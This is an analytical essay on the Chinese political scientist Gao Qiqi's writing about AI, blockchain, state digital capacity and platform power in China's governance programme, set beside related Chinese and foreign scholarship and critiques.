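# Gao Qiqi on the intelligent revolution and state governance in China

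## Who Gao Qiqi is and the political programme he writes within

Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) is a Chinese political scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai. He writes about what governments can do with artificial intelligence, how much power passes to the companies that build it, and how political science should study the change. He has also had a small part in policy, as a member of the expert committee that drew up eight Chinese principles for AI governance in 2019. His arguments start from the "modernisation of the state governance system and governance capacity", a programme the Chinese Communist Party has pursued since 2013.

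### Posts and committee work

In June 2019 Gao worked at East China University of Political Science and Law, also in Shanghai. *Translation* (2019), an English version of the eight principles by the American think tank New America, lists him with that affiliation. A year later Dou (2020), in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, described him as dean of the university's Institute of Political Science. The author biography that the Dutch bookseller Donner carries for his 2024 book still lists him as director of that institute, and also as head of the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Index. It credits him with planning two indices, one measuring states' participation in global governance and the other measuring national governance.

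By September 2025 Gao was a professor and doctoral supervisor in Fudan University's School of International Relations and Public Affairs, according to a page of his staff profile from that month, *加快数字化发展与建设数字中国的政治保障研究* (2025). The page is named after one of his research projects, on the political safeguards for building a "Digital China", which the National Social Science Fund supports as a major project. The author note to his January 2026 article gives the same school and rank. He therefore probably moved to Fudan in 2024 or 2025, though publishers' biographies are often out of date and he could have moved a little earlier.

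The Ministry of Science and Technology set up the AI governance committee in March 2019 to research policy recommendations and look for areas of international cooperation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired it. New America listed seven members, five from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two from companies, the online retailer JD.com and the computer-vision firm Megvii. According to Gao's biography, the committee had eight members. A later appointment might explain the difference.

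On 17 June 2019 the committee published its principles, which include harmony, fairness, privacy and "agile governance", meaning that regulators look for risks and deal with them while the technology is still developing. The members wrote, under the heading of inclusivity, that AI development should avoid data and platform monopolies, and Gao later returned to this subject under his own name. They signed the text collectively, so we cannot credit him with any particular clause.

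He spoke for himself at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2020. In Dou's paraphrase, he named privacy, security and widening social inequity as problems that AI might bring, and warned that they would hinder AI's development if nobody dealt with them fully. He was treating these harms partly as obstacles to the technology. The committee had similarly sought, in its preamble, to coordinate "development and governance", a common pairing in Chinese official writing on AI.

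### The party's programme

"State governance" (国家治理) is what Chinese officials and scholars call the way the party-state runs the country. The official phrase covers both the governance system and governance capacity. The governance system is the country's institutions. The political scientist Yu Keping defined it in 2014 as the institutions and procedures that regulate the exercise of power and maintain public order. Governance capacity is the ability to make those institutions work. In 2013, the party's Central Committee held a plenum, or full meeting, that made modernising both part of the overall goal of reform. It devoted another plenum to the subject in October 2019 and set a timetable.

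Two official texts give a good idea of what the leadership means by this. The party propaganda department of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (2020) reprinted both as study material in *理论学习参考*. One is the speech that Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, gave to the plenum on 31 October 2019. Xi wanted the party to turn the strengths of China's institutions into results in governing. He put party leadership at the head of those institutions, and he counted parliamentary, multi-party and presidential systems among the models that earlier generations had tried without success. So modernisation in this sense does not change the distribution of power at the top. Much of the speech concerns how policy is carried out. Xi complained of officials who ignore the rules, hunt for loopholes or evade supervision, and he asked for monitoring at every stage of a policy. He also encouraged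 local experiments, provided they stay within the centre's overall plan. A leadership with these complaints would have reason to take an interest in systems that record what officials do.

The other text makes the link to technology explicit. Chen Yixin, then secretary-general of the party commission that oversees the police and the courts, published it in the party journal *Qiushi* in February 2020. He described five methods of governing: political leadership, law, moral education, self-government at the grassroots, and "smart" support from technology. In his account, data would help leaders make decisions, warn them of political, financial and public-safety risks, and improve public services. His examples include a national platform for reporting organised crime and a Guangdong service inside the messaging app WeChat. The Guangdong service offered more than 500 procedures, and according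 to Chen it raised the share of business that people completed online from 20% to 81% and saved them 5 billion yuan in a year. He did not explain how the savings were calculated, and he was writing to promote the programme, so the figures are better read as a statement of ambition than as an evaluation.

Chen also worried about private power. He noted that a few very large internet platforms held enormous amounts of data on the economy and society, and said stronger supervision was urgent. Throughout the programme, the state wants to supervise technology companies, but it often cannot build the tools it wants without them.

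Two national plans turned the general goal into technology policy. One was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2017. According to Papagianneas (2023) in *Smart Governance in China's Political-Legal System*, the government aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, build an industry worth a trillion renminbi and take a leading role in setting ethical norms for AI. It also saw AI as a tool for addressing social and environmental problems. Gao's committee was one of the follow-ups to this plan.

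The second plan matters more for his recent work. In February 2023 the Central Committee and the State Council issued the Plan for the Overall Layout of Building a Digital China (数字中国建设整体布局规划). Gao describes it at some length in his 2026 article, *计算政治学的方法论创新、议题拓展与共同体建设* ("Methodological innovation, topic expansion and community building in computational political science"). The leadership divided the social and economic uses of digital technology into five fields:

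- the digital economy
- digital government services
- digital culture
- digital society
- digital "ecological civilisation", the official term for environmental policy

It also told officials to strengthen their "digital thinking" and encouraged universities to open degree programmes in digital subjects and set up research bases.

Gao finds a task for political science in each field. The obvious one is developing rules and capacity for online government, but he also connects the digital economy with political economy through antitrust, and digital culture with the study of ideology. He presents computational political science, a branch that entered China's subject catalogue in 2024, as his discipline's response to the national strategy. This involves some disciplinary self-interest, since a new branch needs posts, students and money, which a national plan can provide. That does not make the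 argument wrong, but it helps explain why he spends more effort showing that political science is useful to the plan than asking whether the plan is a good one.

The programme has continued to develop since then. At its fourth plenum in October 2025, the current Central Committee first used the phrase "coordinated online and offline governance", which *Characteristics and Approaches of National Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats as a response to AI.

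### The intelligent revolution and smart governance

Gao calls the larger change the "intelligent revolution" (智能革命). In the 2026 article he equates it with the fourth industrial revolution and calls intelligence its core feature. He had explained the technical side in *区块链与智能革命的未来* ("Blockchain and the future of the intelligent revolution"), a 2019 article for *Study Times* (学习时报), the newspaper of the Central Party School. He wrote that the internet connected computers, the mobile internet connected phones, and the internet of things extended the connections to objects of every kind. AI then makes those objects behave in a lifelike or humanlike way, so that they can move, process information and deal with one another automatically. He therefore calls AI the first technical basis of the revolution.

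The word "revolution" suggests somewhat more change than he claims has happened so far. When he explained in a 2026 article why "intelligent political science" would have been a poor name for the new branch, he said that AI had not yet reached every part of ordinary people's lives. The article's web sources were accessed in May 2025, so the remark probably predates its publication.

Smart governance (智慧治理) is a narrower idea. It means government that uses data, networks and AI to deliver services, supervise and decide. Peng and Wang (2020), in *Smart Governance from the Perspective of Rule of Law*, say that modernising governance requires it. Another *Study Times* piece, *以智慧治理平台推进国家治理现代化* (2019), proposes a platform with three parts. A "smart brain" links digital systems that agencies now run separately, a government cloud moves data securely and supplies computing power, and "smart media"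 deliver services to the public and collect feedback.

Gao also gives a much more modest, everyday example, a service that Shanghai's Big Data Centre promoted under the name "birth as one matter" (出生一件事). It gathers together the official procedures that parents have to complete after a child is born and lets them handle these digitally. Gao calls this process re-engineering, meaning that officials have to reorganise their own work, because a website that merely sent parents to each office in turn would save them little. He expects government to become more mobile and fluid as such services spread. Nothing in his description depends on AI, though, so the example supports a claim about digital administration better than one about an intelligent revolution.

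Papagianneas defines smart governance less favourably, as new approaches to "social and political control", and groups it with public security and the maintenance of stability. His examples are police forces that analyse data to prevent crimes and courts that automate some judicial tasks. I think the two definitions are compatible, because a database that spares parents a queue can also give officials a good deal of information about the family. Gao's agenda also covers both, since one of the questions he sets for the new discipline is how digital technology might reduce social conflict and keep society stable.

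Papagianneas attributes the official enthusiasm to ideology. As he reads the Marxist-Leninist tradition, a decision is scientific when it rests on exact measurement of reality, so automation seems to make rational government possible. He bases this on a review of 120 Chinese journal articles from 2014 to 2021. The review is good evidence of how scholars argue, but weaker evidence of why a city government buys a particular system, where cost or career incentives may matter more.

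Chinese scholars have also raised doubts. Peng Bo (2020), in *技术治理的限度及其转型* ("The limits of technical governance and its transformation"), argues that governing through technology does not amount to modernised governance. He finds that technology helps most with treating small problems case by case, where the bureaucracy was already strong. It helps much less with large-scale prevention, where the bureaucracy has always been weak, because technology alone cannot fix the defects of the agencies that use it. On this account, the Shanghai service is close to the best case, and its success would be a poor guide to how technology would perform on harder tasks.

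### A guide to the main works

Criticism like Peng Bo's shows that there is some room for argument inside the programme. *Smart courts, smart justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024) describes academic publishing as one of the few safe forms of political participation open to Chinese intellectuals. Readers cannot tell from the party's vocabulary alone whether a scholar who uses it is endorsing a policy or trying to shape it.

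The dates are a little more informative. Gao's *Study Times* article on blockchain came out before the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held its study session on the technology on 24 October 2019. His article on state digital capacity was in a January 2023 issue, a month before the Digital China plan. This is no evidence that he influenced either decision, but he was evidently not just writing commentary on documents that had already appeared. His main works are:

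- **2018:** 《人工智能：驯服赛维坦》 (*Artificial Intelligence: Taming the Saiweitan*), a book from Shanghai Jiao Tong University Press, whose title plays on 利维坦, the Chinese for Leviathan.
- **2019:** "Blockchain and the future of the intelligent revolution", on blockchain as a partner technology to AI. The original link carries the date 23 August, while a later repost gives 27 September.
- **January 2023:** 《国家数字能力：数字革命中的国家治理能力建设》 ("State digital capacity"), in 《中国社会科学》, on whether digitalisation strengthens or weakens the state.
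- **May 2023:** 《GPT技术的全球治理方案：一个技术多边主义的框架》, in 《当代世界》, a "technological multilateralist" framework for the global governance of GPT technology.
- **2024:** *Artificial Intelligence Governance and the Blockchain Revolution* (2024), an English-language book with Jiteng Zhang, on the two technologies as a pair.
- **January 2026:** the article on computational political science, which sets out methods and topics for the new branch.

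The full 2019 and 2026 articles are free to read online. Springer sells the 2024 book and makes its abstract freely available. The Romanian bookseller Books Express lists the book's six chapters, which begin with the intelligent revolution and end with "Intelligent Civilization and Intelligent Social Science".

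## AI and blockchain as instruments of government

Gao's case for blockchain starts from bookkeeping. In "Blockchain and the future of the intelligent revolution" he calls it a key power in human societies and notes that a central body has usually held it. With a blockchain, several parties keep copies of the same ledger, and cryptography makes it hard for any of them to change old entries unnoticed.

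Participants in a blockchain collect new entries into a block and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the input. Each block also contains the previous block's fingerprint, so hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, dₙ), where H is the hash function and dₙ the new entries. Changing an old entry changes its block's fingerprint and every later one, and the other participants can spot the mismatch with their own copies. A forger must control enough of the network to get the false version accepted. An introduction in the 2020 Nanjing party reader puts the threshold at 51% of the nodes, the computers that hold copies, and calls this unattainable in practice. That may be right for a network of thousands of strangers, but it is much less likely to be right for a network of five government offices.

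Gao thinks blockchain comes close to what social scientists mean by governance, a word they associate with several centres, openness and trust. He prefers to call it "multi-centred" (多中心) rather than "decentralised", the term many writers use, because he thinks it still has centres, but more than one. He also argues that blockchain adds trust, because people can rely on algorithms to check the record, while others say it removes the need for trust. Not everyone adopted his wording, and a *Study Times* article of April 2020 still put decentralisation first among blockchain's features.

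The introduction in the Nanjing reader suggests that both camps are partly right. A public chain such as Bitcoin's is fully decentralised and open to anyone. A consortium chain is multi-centred and admits only chosen members, while one organisation controls a private chain. Gao's description fits the consortium type, which a government would find easiest to accept. If a bank, a court and a tax bureau each hold a copy, none of them can quietly rewrite a debt, unless they all answer to the same city leadership, in which case one instruction could change every copy. Gao does not discuss how independent his centres would need to be.

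Some Chinese scholars expected blockchain to change government more deeply than Gao did. Yu Yuxin and Zhang Yugui (2020), two economists in Shanghai, thought the state would become a special node among near equals, and that trust in mathematics would replace trust in official authority. They recognized that this could weaken the administration, and proposed giving regulators their own nodes. Gao's multi-centred ledger would require less change, which makes it easier to combine with the party's programme.

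### What blockchain would do for AI

Gao expects AI to run into two difficulties. One is security, since terrorists could hack driverless cars, critical infrastructure or medical devices. He proposes that many parties keep a full record of network activity. Investigators could then identify a hacker more accurately, and severe punishment would deter others.

The other difficulty is privacy. As intelligent devices multiply, personal information leaks more easily and criminals trade it as property. Gao proposes that data holders keep the originals and share them under encryption. Users would receive different keys for different tasks, and each use would leave a time stamp so that misuse could be traced.

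He also expects intelligent devices to become a burden if a household has dozens of them and people must manage every interaction between them. Smart contracts, which are coded agreements that execute automatically when set conditions are met, would let the devices handle these interactions without human management. Gao insists that these contracts follow basic human values and common rules of conduct. He calls AI and blockchain the A and B sides of the intelligent revolution, after their English initials.

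The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence Governance and the Blockchain Revolution* uses Marxist terms to describe AI as a revolution in productivity and blockchain as one in production relations, which include who owns and controls the means of production. It also lists fairness among the problems that blockchain should help to solve. The fairness claim seems too strong. A ledger can show the terms on which a hospital released data to a company, but law and bargaining power decide who profits from the data. Storing copies of a biased credit score at ten organisations also does not reduce its bias.

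The book's abstract describes it as the first professional academic work in China to treat AI and blockchain together. *Blockchain+AI* (Qu and Lin, 2019) had covered the combination in Chinese by April 2019, but it was partly for entrepreneurs and investors, so the claim holds only if "academic" is read narrowly. Gao also published an article, 《智能革命与国家治理现代化初探》 ("A preliminary study of the intelligent revolution and the modernisation of state governance"), in issue 7 of 《中国社会科学》 in 2020.

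### A hacked driverless car

Gao mentions driverless cars only briefly. Suppose one is travelling at 50 km/h when someone uses a stolen maintenance key to send it a false instruction to turn. It turns and hits a cyclist. The carmaker, the traffic authority, an insurer and the police each hold a copy of a ledger that covers the car's messages.

The ledger would contain the instruction, the key used to sign it, the time, the software version and the car's sensor data. The carmaker might want to delete evidence of poor security after the crash, but it could not do so without the other three noticing. An ordinary log on the company's own server gives much less protection.

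But the entry would not prove that the key's owner sent the instruction, because here a thief sent it. Investigators would learn which account the thief used and perhaps a network address, though that too might belong to someone else. If the attacker instead fooled the sensors, for example by projecting a false lane marking onto the road, the ledger would preserve the false reading intact. An attacker who controlled the car's computer could also stop it from reporting or make it report invented events.

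The ledger also would not prevent the crash. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so it cannot wait for four organisations to confirm each instruction. Any practical system would act on the instruction first and record it afterwards. Gao's security argument therefore relies on deterrence, which works best on people whom the police can identify and reach. His example is terrorism, and a terrorist or a hacker abroad may care little about prosecution in China.

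Gao writes that multi-centred records can prove the authenticity of internet activity. They can show that nobody has changed an entry since the parties accepted it, but not that the entry was true to begin with. Six months before his article, the Chinese Institute of Electronics (2019) had already listed the truth of data entering the chain among the problems that businesses had to solve, and noted that blockchain had no large-scale use in the real economy. Zhang Jiaxing, Xie Yi and Peng Kaiping (2020), in 《区块链与社会治理：契合、优势与风险》, wrote that a trustworthy system does not make the people who enter data into it trustworthy, and that there was still no effective defence against data falsified outside the system.

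The problem is smaller when the entry itself is the fact. A bitcoin payment happens in the ledger, so there is nothing outside to compare it with. The same is largely true of a certificate that an agency issues on a chain. Food, roads and car crashes exist outside the ledger, so a person or sensor has to record information about them. This fits the view of Guo Xunhua (2018) of Tsinghua University, who argued in 《区块链的边界》 ("The boundaries of blockchain") that blockchain is not a universal solution and that its reach depends on how well it suits the needs of each field.

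### Recording everything and protecting privacy

Gao proposes keeping full records to guard against hackers and controlling access to prevent leaks, but does not explain how the two fit together. Engineers could partly reconcile them by keeping encrypted personal files outside the ledger and entering only the files' cryptographic fingerprints and a list of who opened them. A hospital could then show that an insurer had opened a patient's file at 10:04 without showing the file to every participant.

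Even so, the list reveals a good deal. If a cancer clinic has opened someone's file, an observer can guess the diagnosis. A key limits who may read a file, but a reader can copy what is on the screen without leaving a time stamp. A harder conflict is that Gao counts a degree of anonymity among blockchain's benefits but also wants the record to reveal who the hackers are. Nobody knows in advance who will turn out to be a hacker, so officials would need a way to link every account to a person.

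The permanence of blockchain records also causes problems. Zhang, Xie and Peng worried that a person who once broke a rule, perhaps by accident, would carry a record that others could see and nobody could change, which might push the person towards worse conduct. Computer scientists have looked for ways around this, and Yuan Yong and Wang Fei-Yue (2020) wrote a paper on the models and techniques of "editable" blockchains. An editable ledger could allow for mistakes and forgiveness, but people would again have to trust whoever could edit it.

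Gao wants the system to protect people from hackers and data traders. But if a government agency issues the keys, encryption may keep the traders out while the agency can still read everything. A complete record of network activity, like the data behind Shanghai's birth service, could support public services or political control. Zeng (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and China’s Authoritarian Governance*, argues that the Chinese state uses digital tools for both.

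Gao calls two-way recording a form of open supervision, and time stamps could in principle restrain officials as well. A citizen might see that a police officer had opened her file and ask why. But she would need a right to see the log and somewhere to complain, and the technology provides neither. The article would be stronger if Gao had called for both.

In his 2026 article, Gao proposes using federated learning and homomorphic encryption to protect the data in a system for political research. Federated learning trains a model while the data stay with their holders, and homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data without decrypting them. These methods reduce how much anyone has to reveal, so they seem to protect privacy better than a record of who has viewed the data.

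### Contracts between machines and between states

The requirement that smart contracts respect human values is hard to put into code. For example, a car charger and a home battery might agree to trade electricity whenever the price falls below a set level. If the battery is keeping a medical device running one night, a person would stop the sale, but the contract will go ahead unless its programmer anticipated this. Zhang, Xie and Peng make the general point that automatic execution involves no judgement about whether the result is lawful or just, so the rules have to be fair before the code runs.

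Code can also fail to do what its writers intended. Zhang and his co-authors cite The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to drain much of its money. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted a version of the ledger that returned the funds. People had to step in and decide what the contract should have done, and Gao's household would need someone with the power to do the same.

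In 2026 he extended the idea to international relations. States could write an agreement into a smart contract, which would execute once the conditions were met and so bring some certainty to their relations. He also suggested a global digital currency on a blockchain, which could give global governance further legitimacy and a source of income. He offered both as topics for research and did not develop either in detail.

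Suppose, for example, that each state in a climate agreement deposits money, and the contract transfers part of the deposit if the state's emissions exceed its limit. The code can make the payment, but someone still has to measure the emissions, and a government that disputes the payment will dispute the measurement. The states also have to hand over the money beforehand, which requires much of the commitment the contract was supposed to supply. The code may have nothing to execute for promises such as withdrawing troops. So the proposal looks most plausible for payments that depend on figures all sides already accept.

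The global currency fits poorly with another passage of the same article, where Gao describes Bitcoin as a revolt against state sovereignty and says its virtual "Bitcoin nation" seems to fall apart as states tighten regulation. He does not explain why those states would welcome a currency above them.

### Core technology, pilots and standards

Gao's 2019 article ends with three proposals for China:

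- **Core technology.** Western companies and associations had promoted the main blockchain systems, among them Bitcoin, Ethereum and Hyperledger, and Chinese firms mostly built applications on top. Because of the trade conflict with the United States, he wanted domestic replacements.
- **Regional pilots.** Some local governments should try out a state digital currency, and companies should run trials of their own. He was drawing on the reform era, when many changes began as local experiments.
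- **Standards.** The pilots should produce Chinese technical and social standards, since standards influence the direction of later competition.

Some evidence supports the first concern. Wang Jingxian, Yan Yafei and He Xiao (2021) found that China was the largest source of blockchain patents, but that the most cited ones generally came from the United States. Leading American organisations also filed around the world, while Chinese ones filed mainly at home. However, the three systems Gao names are open source, so anyone can copy and modify the code, and a foreign government cannot cut off the supply as it can with chips. The people who maintain a system do influence how it develops, which makes the case for standards stronger than the case for replacing everything.

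The leadership soon took a similar position. Xinhua reported that at a Politburo session in October 2019, Xi called for breakthroughs in core blockchain technology, more power over international rules, and deeper integration of blockchain with AI.

Gao's example in support of pilots is weaker. He took Libra, a digital currency Facebook had just announced, as a sign that the United States was also using pilots. But Libra was a private company's plan, and American regulators and members of Congress resisted it until its backers gave up in 2022.

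Some pilots were already under way in China, and others followed. According to the April 2020 *Study Times* article, more than 20 provinces had policies to promote the blockchain industry. Zhang, Xie and Peng describe a housing-fund office in Hainan that used a blockchain to issue certificates, an "identity chain" in Guiyang, and a charity that let donors track their money. They report a great gain in efficiency in Hainan but give no figures. Hainan is also an easy case, because the office creates the record it certifies. In the food-tracing scheme they also mention, by contrast, shoppers scan a code and see what someone in the supply chain has entered.

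The digital currency went further. The People's Bank of China began public trials of a digital yuan in 2020 and later extended them from a few cities to much of the country. Gao had asked for something close to this, but the central bank manages the currency centrally, so we can learn little from its progress about multi-centred ledgers. By 2026 he was describing state digital currency as a typical case of the state absorbing digital power from outside, which is a less pluralist idea than his original one.

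Blockchain is no longer a separate topic in Chinese debate. Hu, in *Paradoxical Infrastructuring*, traces how the state at different times promoted, tamed and reused the technology, while developers and investors kept talking of decentralisation and profited from the version that the state allowed. After the boom ended, many of the hopes for trustworthy systems shifted to AI, as did some of the people involved. Technical work on combining the two continues, including Lv, Yang and Zheng's 360-page *Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain* (2025). Gao has also come to emphasise blockchain less. It was half of his intelligent revolution in 2019, but the 2026 article lists it as one of several digital technologies, alongside cloud computing and the metaverse.

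## The state's digital capacity and the power of technology companies

A government that wants shared ledgers or automated services needs people who can build them, and in China many of those people work for companies. Gao took up this problem in January 2023 in an article on what the digital revolution requires of the state, "State digital capacity". In his 2026 article, he argued that the state does not fully command the skills needed to use the data that digital systems produce. This was his objection to the simple argument that more data makes the state stronger because governing depends on information. Internet platforms are far ahead of the state in talent and in their grasp of new technology, and for the most part the state reacts to them.

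### Four kinds of state

In the 2023 article Gao divides governance capacity into the capacity to keep order, to empower people and to innovate, and gives each a digital counterpart. He then assesses states by their autonomy and their embeddedness. In research on economic development, where these terms are common, an autonomous state can pursue its own goals without powerful interests bending them. An embedded state has close enough ties with firms and society to learn from them and win their cooperation. Gao distinguishes four types, and their names suggest this arrangement:

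| | Strong embeddedness | Weak embeddedness |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong autonomy** | Strong on both sides and balanced (双强平衡型) | Strong state control (国家强力型) |
| **Weak autonomy** | Societal flexibility (社会灵活型) | Vulnerable on both sides (双重脆弱型) |

Gao places China under societal flexibility, though many foreign readers would expect strong state control. He does so because the state reaches its digital goals mainly by entrusting work to platform companies and encouraging the public to take part online. He warns that this exposes the country to a "crisis of delegated governance" and wants China to move towards the balanced type.

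Such a crisis might arise in the policing of online fraud. The police see victims' complaints, while a platform sees the accounts, messages and payments, so it makes sense to ask the platform to find the fraudsters. But the police then have trouble telling whether it is missing cases or going easy on merchants who bring in a lot of revenue. The law professor Shan Yong (2026) nevertheless recommends platform-based governance as a response to new forms of cybercrime, and he also argues in terms of state capacity. Gao's worry therefore applies to policing as well as to public services.

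Meng Tianguang and Wu Peilin (2024), two political scientists at Tsinghua University, describe the same difficulty in 《算法政治》 ("Politics of algorithms"), a review of research on how governments use algorithms. Agencies that buy a system usually take little part in designing it. They know little about how it works and cannot explain its mistakes, so the supplier can mislead or capture them. An agency that builds its own system keeps control and gains expertise, but few agencies have the staff or money to do this. Universities and volunteers can help with smaller tools but tend to do badly on large, complex ones.

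Gao says the state must rely on key technology companies and also strengthen its own digital capacity. Building that capacity would be expensive because a city would have to compete with those companies for engineers. It might cost less to hire only enough engineers to test what the city buys.

### Money, models and digital power

Gao says that a digital currency lets the state absorb outside power, and private payment services illustrate his point. Alipay and WeChat Pay came to handle most mobile payments in China, and the digital yuan makes the central bank less dependent on their records to see how money moves. But the state absorbs only part of this power, because the central bank also distributes the digital yuan through banks in which the companies behind those services hold large stakes, and most people were already used to the private apps.

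He also asks whether the state might take on a digital form, and so have both a physical and a digital side. For countries whose own companies cannot develop large AI models independently, he raises the more immediate sovereignty question of whose model they are using and whether they can regulate it effectively. China is better placed than most countries because it has strong domestic developers. It depends on these companies partly because it relies less on foreign ones.

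In 《技术置换权力》 ("Technology displacement power"), Mei Lirun (2023) goes further than Gao on what companies gain. He argues that data and algorithms have become sources of power, and that very large companies turn a state with a single centre of power into one with several. By contrast, *A Theoretical Genealogy of Digital Power* (2024) treats the idea that digital power has moved beyond the state as an illusion, though it accepts that the state has become technologically dependent.

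Events in China fit the second view somewhat better. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the owner of Alipay, two days before trading was due to begin. The following April they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Neither company could do much about it, so the state is not weak in the ordinary sense. Gao's claim is more convincing if it is about what officials know. When officials do not understand a product, they can still halt it, but they will struggle to identify which part needs fixing.

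### How much to regulate

The gap in knowledge makes regulation harder. Gao expects most digital innovation to come from companies and to need something like a regulatory sandbox, a space where firms can try a product under relaxed rules. He thinks innovation happens more easily where regulation is weak or absent, but the government also has to mediate between interests in society and prevent harm. He concludes that too much regulation and a complete lack of it would both hold back digitalisation.

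He applies the same reasoning to capital. Strict regulation can restrain companies and break up monopolies, but it may slow the country's technological progress. Original innovation needs innovative companies, which need capital. Gao therefore wants companies to use capital as a tool for innovation under the rule of law, without pursuing excessive monopoly or severely exploiting people's digital labour. He mentions the dispute over whether gig work is new employment or worse exploitation, but does not settle it.

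This is a reasonable description of the problem, but it gives regulators little guidance. Gao does not say how much monopoly is excessive or who should decide. He also tends to treat regulation as a single quantity, though different rules can have opposite effects. Alibaba was fined for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms. Stopping that practice limits Alibaba but may well help innovation by giving its competitors a chance. A long approval process for every new app would probably hinder it.

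Chinese policy has moved back and forth between the two dangers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period from 2017 to early 2020 the "go-go era" of Chinese AI policy. The campaign against the platforms followed, but in February 2025 Xi met Alibaba's founder Jack Ma and other entrepreneurs to encourage private business. It is hard to tell from these shifts whether the leadership was finding the right balance or overcorrecting.

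### Letting people complain online

Social media present the state with another trade-off. Gao suggests that people who vent their anger online may be less likely to join a social movement. But others may recognise their own grievances in what they read, and this may start a larger movement. He calls this a paradox and does not resolve it.

Two episodes from the pandemic show both possibilities. When the doctor Li Wenliang died in February 2020, after police had reprimanded him for warning colleagues about the virus, a huge number of people expressed anger online, but there was no wave of street protests. In November 2022 a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, and many people blamed Covid restrictions for hampering the victims' escape. This time the online anger was accompanied by protests in several cities. The two episodes are hard to compare because in early 2020 people were afraid of infection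 and many could not leave home, whereas by late 2022 they had lived with restrictions for almost three years. Still, the contrast suggests that the effect of venting depends on whether people share a grievance they can act on together.

Gao discusses the valve mainly as a means of keeping society stable and says less about the other uses of complaints. A post about a dangerous building might calm the person who wrote it, but it could also get the building repaired. An official who judges the system by the number of protests would not notice whether the repair was made.

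### What algorithms do to officials and citizens

Power also shifts inside government. Meng and Wu find that data scientists and companies gain influence when agencies need them to build and run algorithms, and that the departments in charge of the systems gain influence relative to other departments. Higher levels of government may also learn things that lower levels used to keep to themselves. Mei describes a similar change, in which "hub" departments sit above the others like the top of an umbrella. Technocratic power in this sense can belong to government departments, such as a city's data bureau, as well as to companies like Alibaba.

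For individual officials, Meng and Wu distinguish between replacement and assistance. If software decides who receives a benefit, the official loses discretion and is left to monitor the system and handle exceptions. If it only offers advice, the official may gain discretion, because she can choose how to use that advice. The technology alone does not determine the outcome. In research they cite on predictive policing, German police ended up with an "algorithmic cage" of tighter hierarchy, while Dutch police ended up with an "algorithmic colleague" that supported cooperation.

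The gain in discretion may be smaller than it looks. Suppose a program marks a family as a likely fraud risk and a caseworker disagrees. If she overrides the program and the family turns out to be cheating, she will have to explain herself, but if she follows it and it is wrong, she can blame the program. In a bureaucracy whose leaders want monitoring at every stage, many officials would probably follow the program.

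Citizens are often worse off. According to Meng and Wu, automated decisions can displace public participation and expert review, and an agency can avoid responsibility by saying that nobody can explain the result or that a contractor built the system. People with money and connections can more easily exploit the rules, while someone who refuses to be digitised may lose access to services. The state also gains softer methods of control. It can act on predictions before anything has happened, or design a system to steer people towards the choice it prefers.

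Meng and Wu's most serious example comes from the Netherlands. The tax authority began using a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013, and in 2019 it emerged that the system had wrongly classed tens of thousands of parents as possible fraudsters. The cabinet resigned over this in 2021. A Dutch court had also stopped SyRI, another system for detecting welfare fraud, after the government refused to disclose how it worked. They also cite a 2022 count of 61 government projects that officials in several countries had cancelled or suspended.

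Most of this evidence is foreign and consists of single cases, as they acknowledge, so it shows what can go wrong more than how often it does. The Dutch failures came to light because courts, journalists and members of parliament could press the government for answers. These checks are much weaker in China, so a shorter list of known failures there would not show that its systems work better.

### A state too weak or too strong

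In *An Ounce of Prevention* (2020), Ren Jiantao, a liberal political scientist at Tsinghua, worries more about the state than about companies. He argues that modern public management took its ideal of efficiency from business and let justice become secondary. It was also based on the assumption that the world is predictable, and new technology will disrupt that predictability. Ren therefore thinks more efficient administration is not enough. He says centralised states should stop using technology to control people and start using it to benefit them, with democracy, the rule of law and limits on power.

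Parts of his argument are weak. He moves from uncertainty in quantum physics to uncertainty in politics with little to connect them, and he mentions unconfirmed reports that nearly 60 species of aliens live on Earth. David Ownby, his translator, finds his hopes for democratic renewal radically optimistic. But the case for limiting power doesn't depend on the physics, only on the premise that officials sometimes misuse a tool that lets them control people with little effort.

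In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 bank depositors red, which restricted their movement although they posed no particular health risk. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' savings, and some of the customers were travelling to the city to protest. The city later punished five officials. Alibaba and Tencent had helped cities build the first health codes in 2020, so the case fits Gao's account of a state that depends on companies. But the officials chose the targets, and they could have abused a health code built entirely by government engineers in the same way.

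Gao's concern is more convincing in other cases. If a delivery company's algorithm sets deadlines that push riders to run red lights, limits on government power will not protect them, but a regulator with engineers who can examine the algorithm might. A state can thus be too weak to supervise a company while still having more power than a citizen can resist. Depending on the company may even increase that power by giving the state data it could not have collected alone.

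Gao and Ren conflict mainly over access to that data. A regulator who wants to check the delivery company needs its records, but complete records also show where every rider and customer has been. Samples with the names removed would often be enough for an audit. For anything more, an independent court could decide whether the state's reason was good enough. Gao's framework has no obvious place for that court, because autonomy and embeddedness both describe what the state can do.

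Gao could reply that his goal was never just a stronger state. He treats strong state control and the balance he recommends as separate types, and he counts empowerment as part of governance capacity. His earlier preference for several centres would also support this reply. In 2026 he wrote that politics should guide computing, and asked whether digital technology was deepening democracy or distorting it.

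This is a fair answer to anyone who reads Gao as an advocate of unlimited state power, but it is less convincing as an answer to Ren, because close ties with society can bring the state information and cooperation without giving anyone the right to refuse. Gao applies the rule of law here to companies and their capital. He also prefers the name "computational political science" to "the politics of technology" (技术政治学), partly because he thinks the latter's strong critical tradition makes it less constructive. That preference may explain why he says more about building capacity than about restraining it.

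Gao could have said more without leaving the official vocabulary, as Chen Mingming did in an article of January 2023, the same month as "State digital capacity". Chen, a professor at the Fudan school where Gao now works, accepts that the government will lead digital reform for a long time, but warns that "smart government" can turn into "smart control". He criticises officials who assigned yellow and red health codes without legal grounds. He wants the law to govern data collection and the public to have access to raw data, so that officials cannot decide alone what to reveal. He writes that digital reform will have failed if it traps people in a "digital Leviathan".

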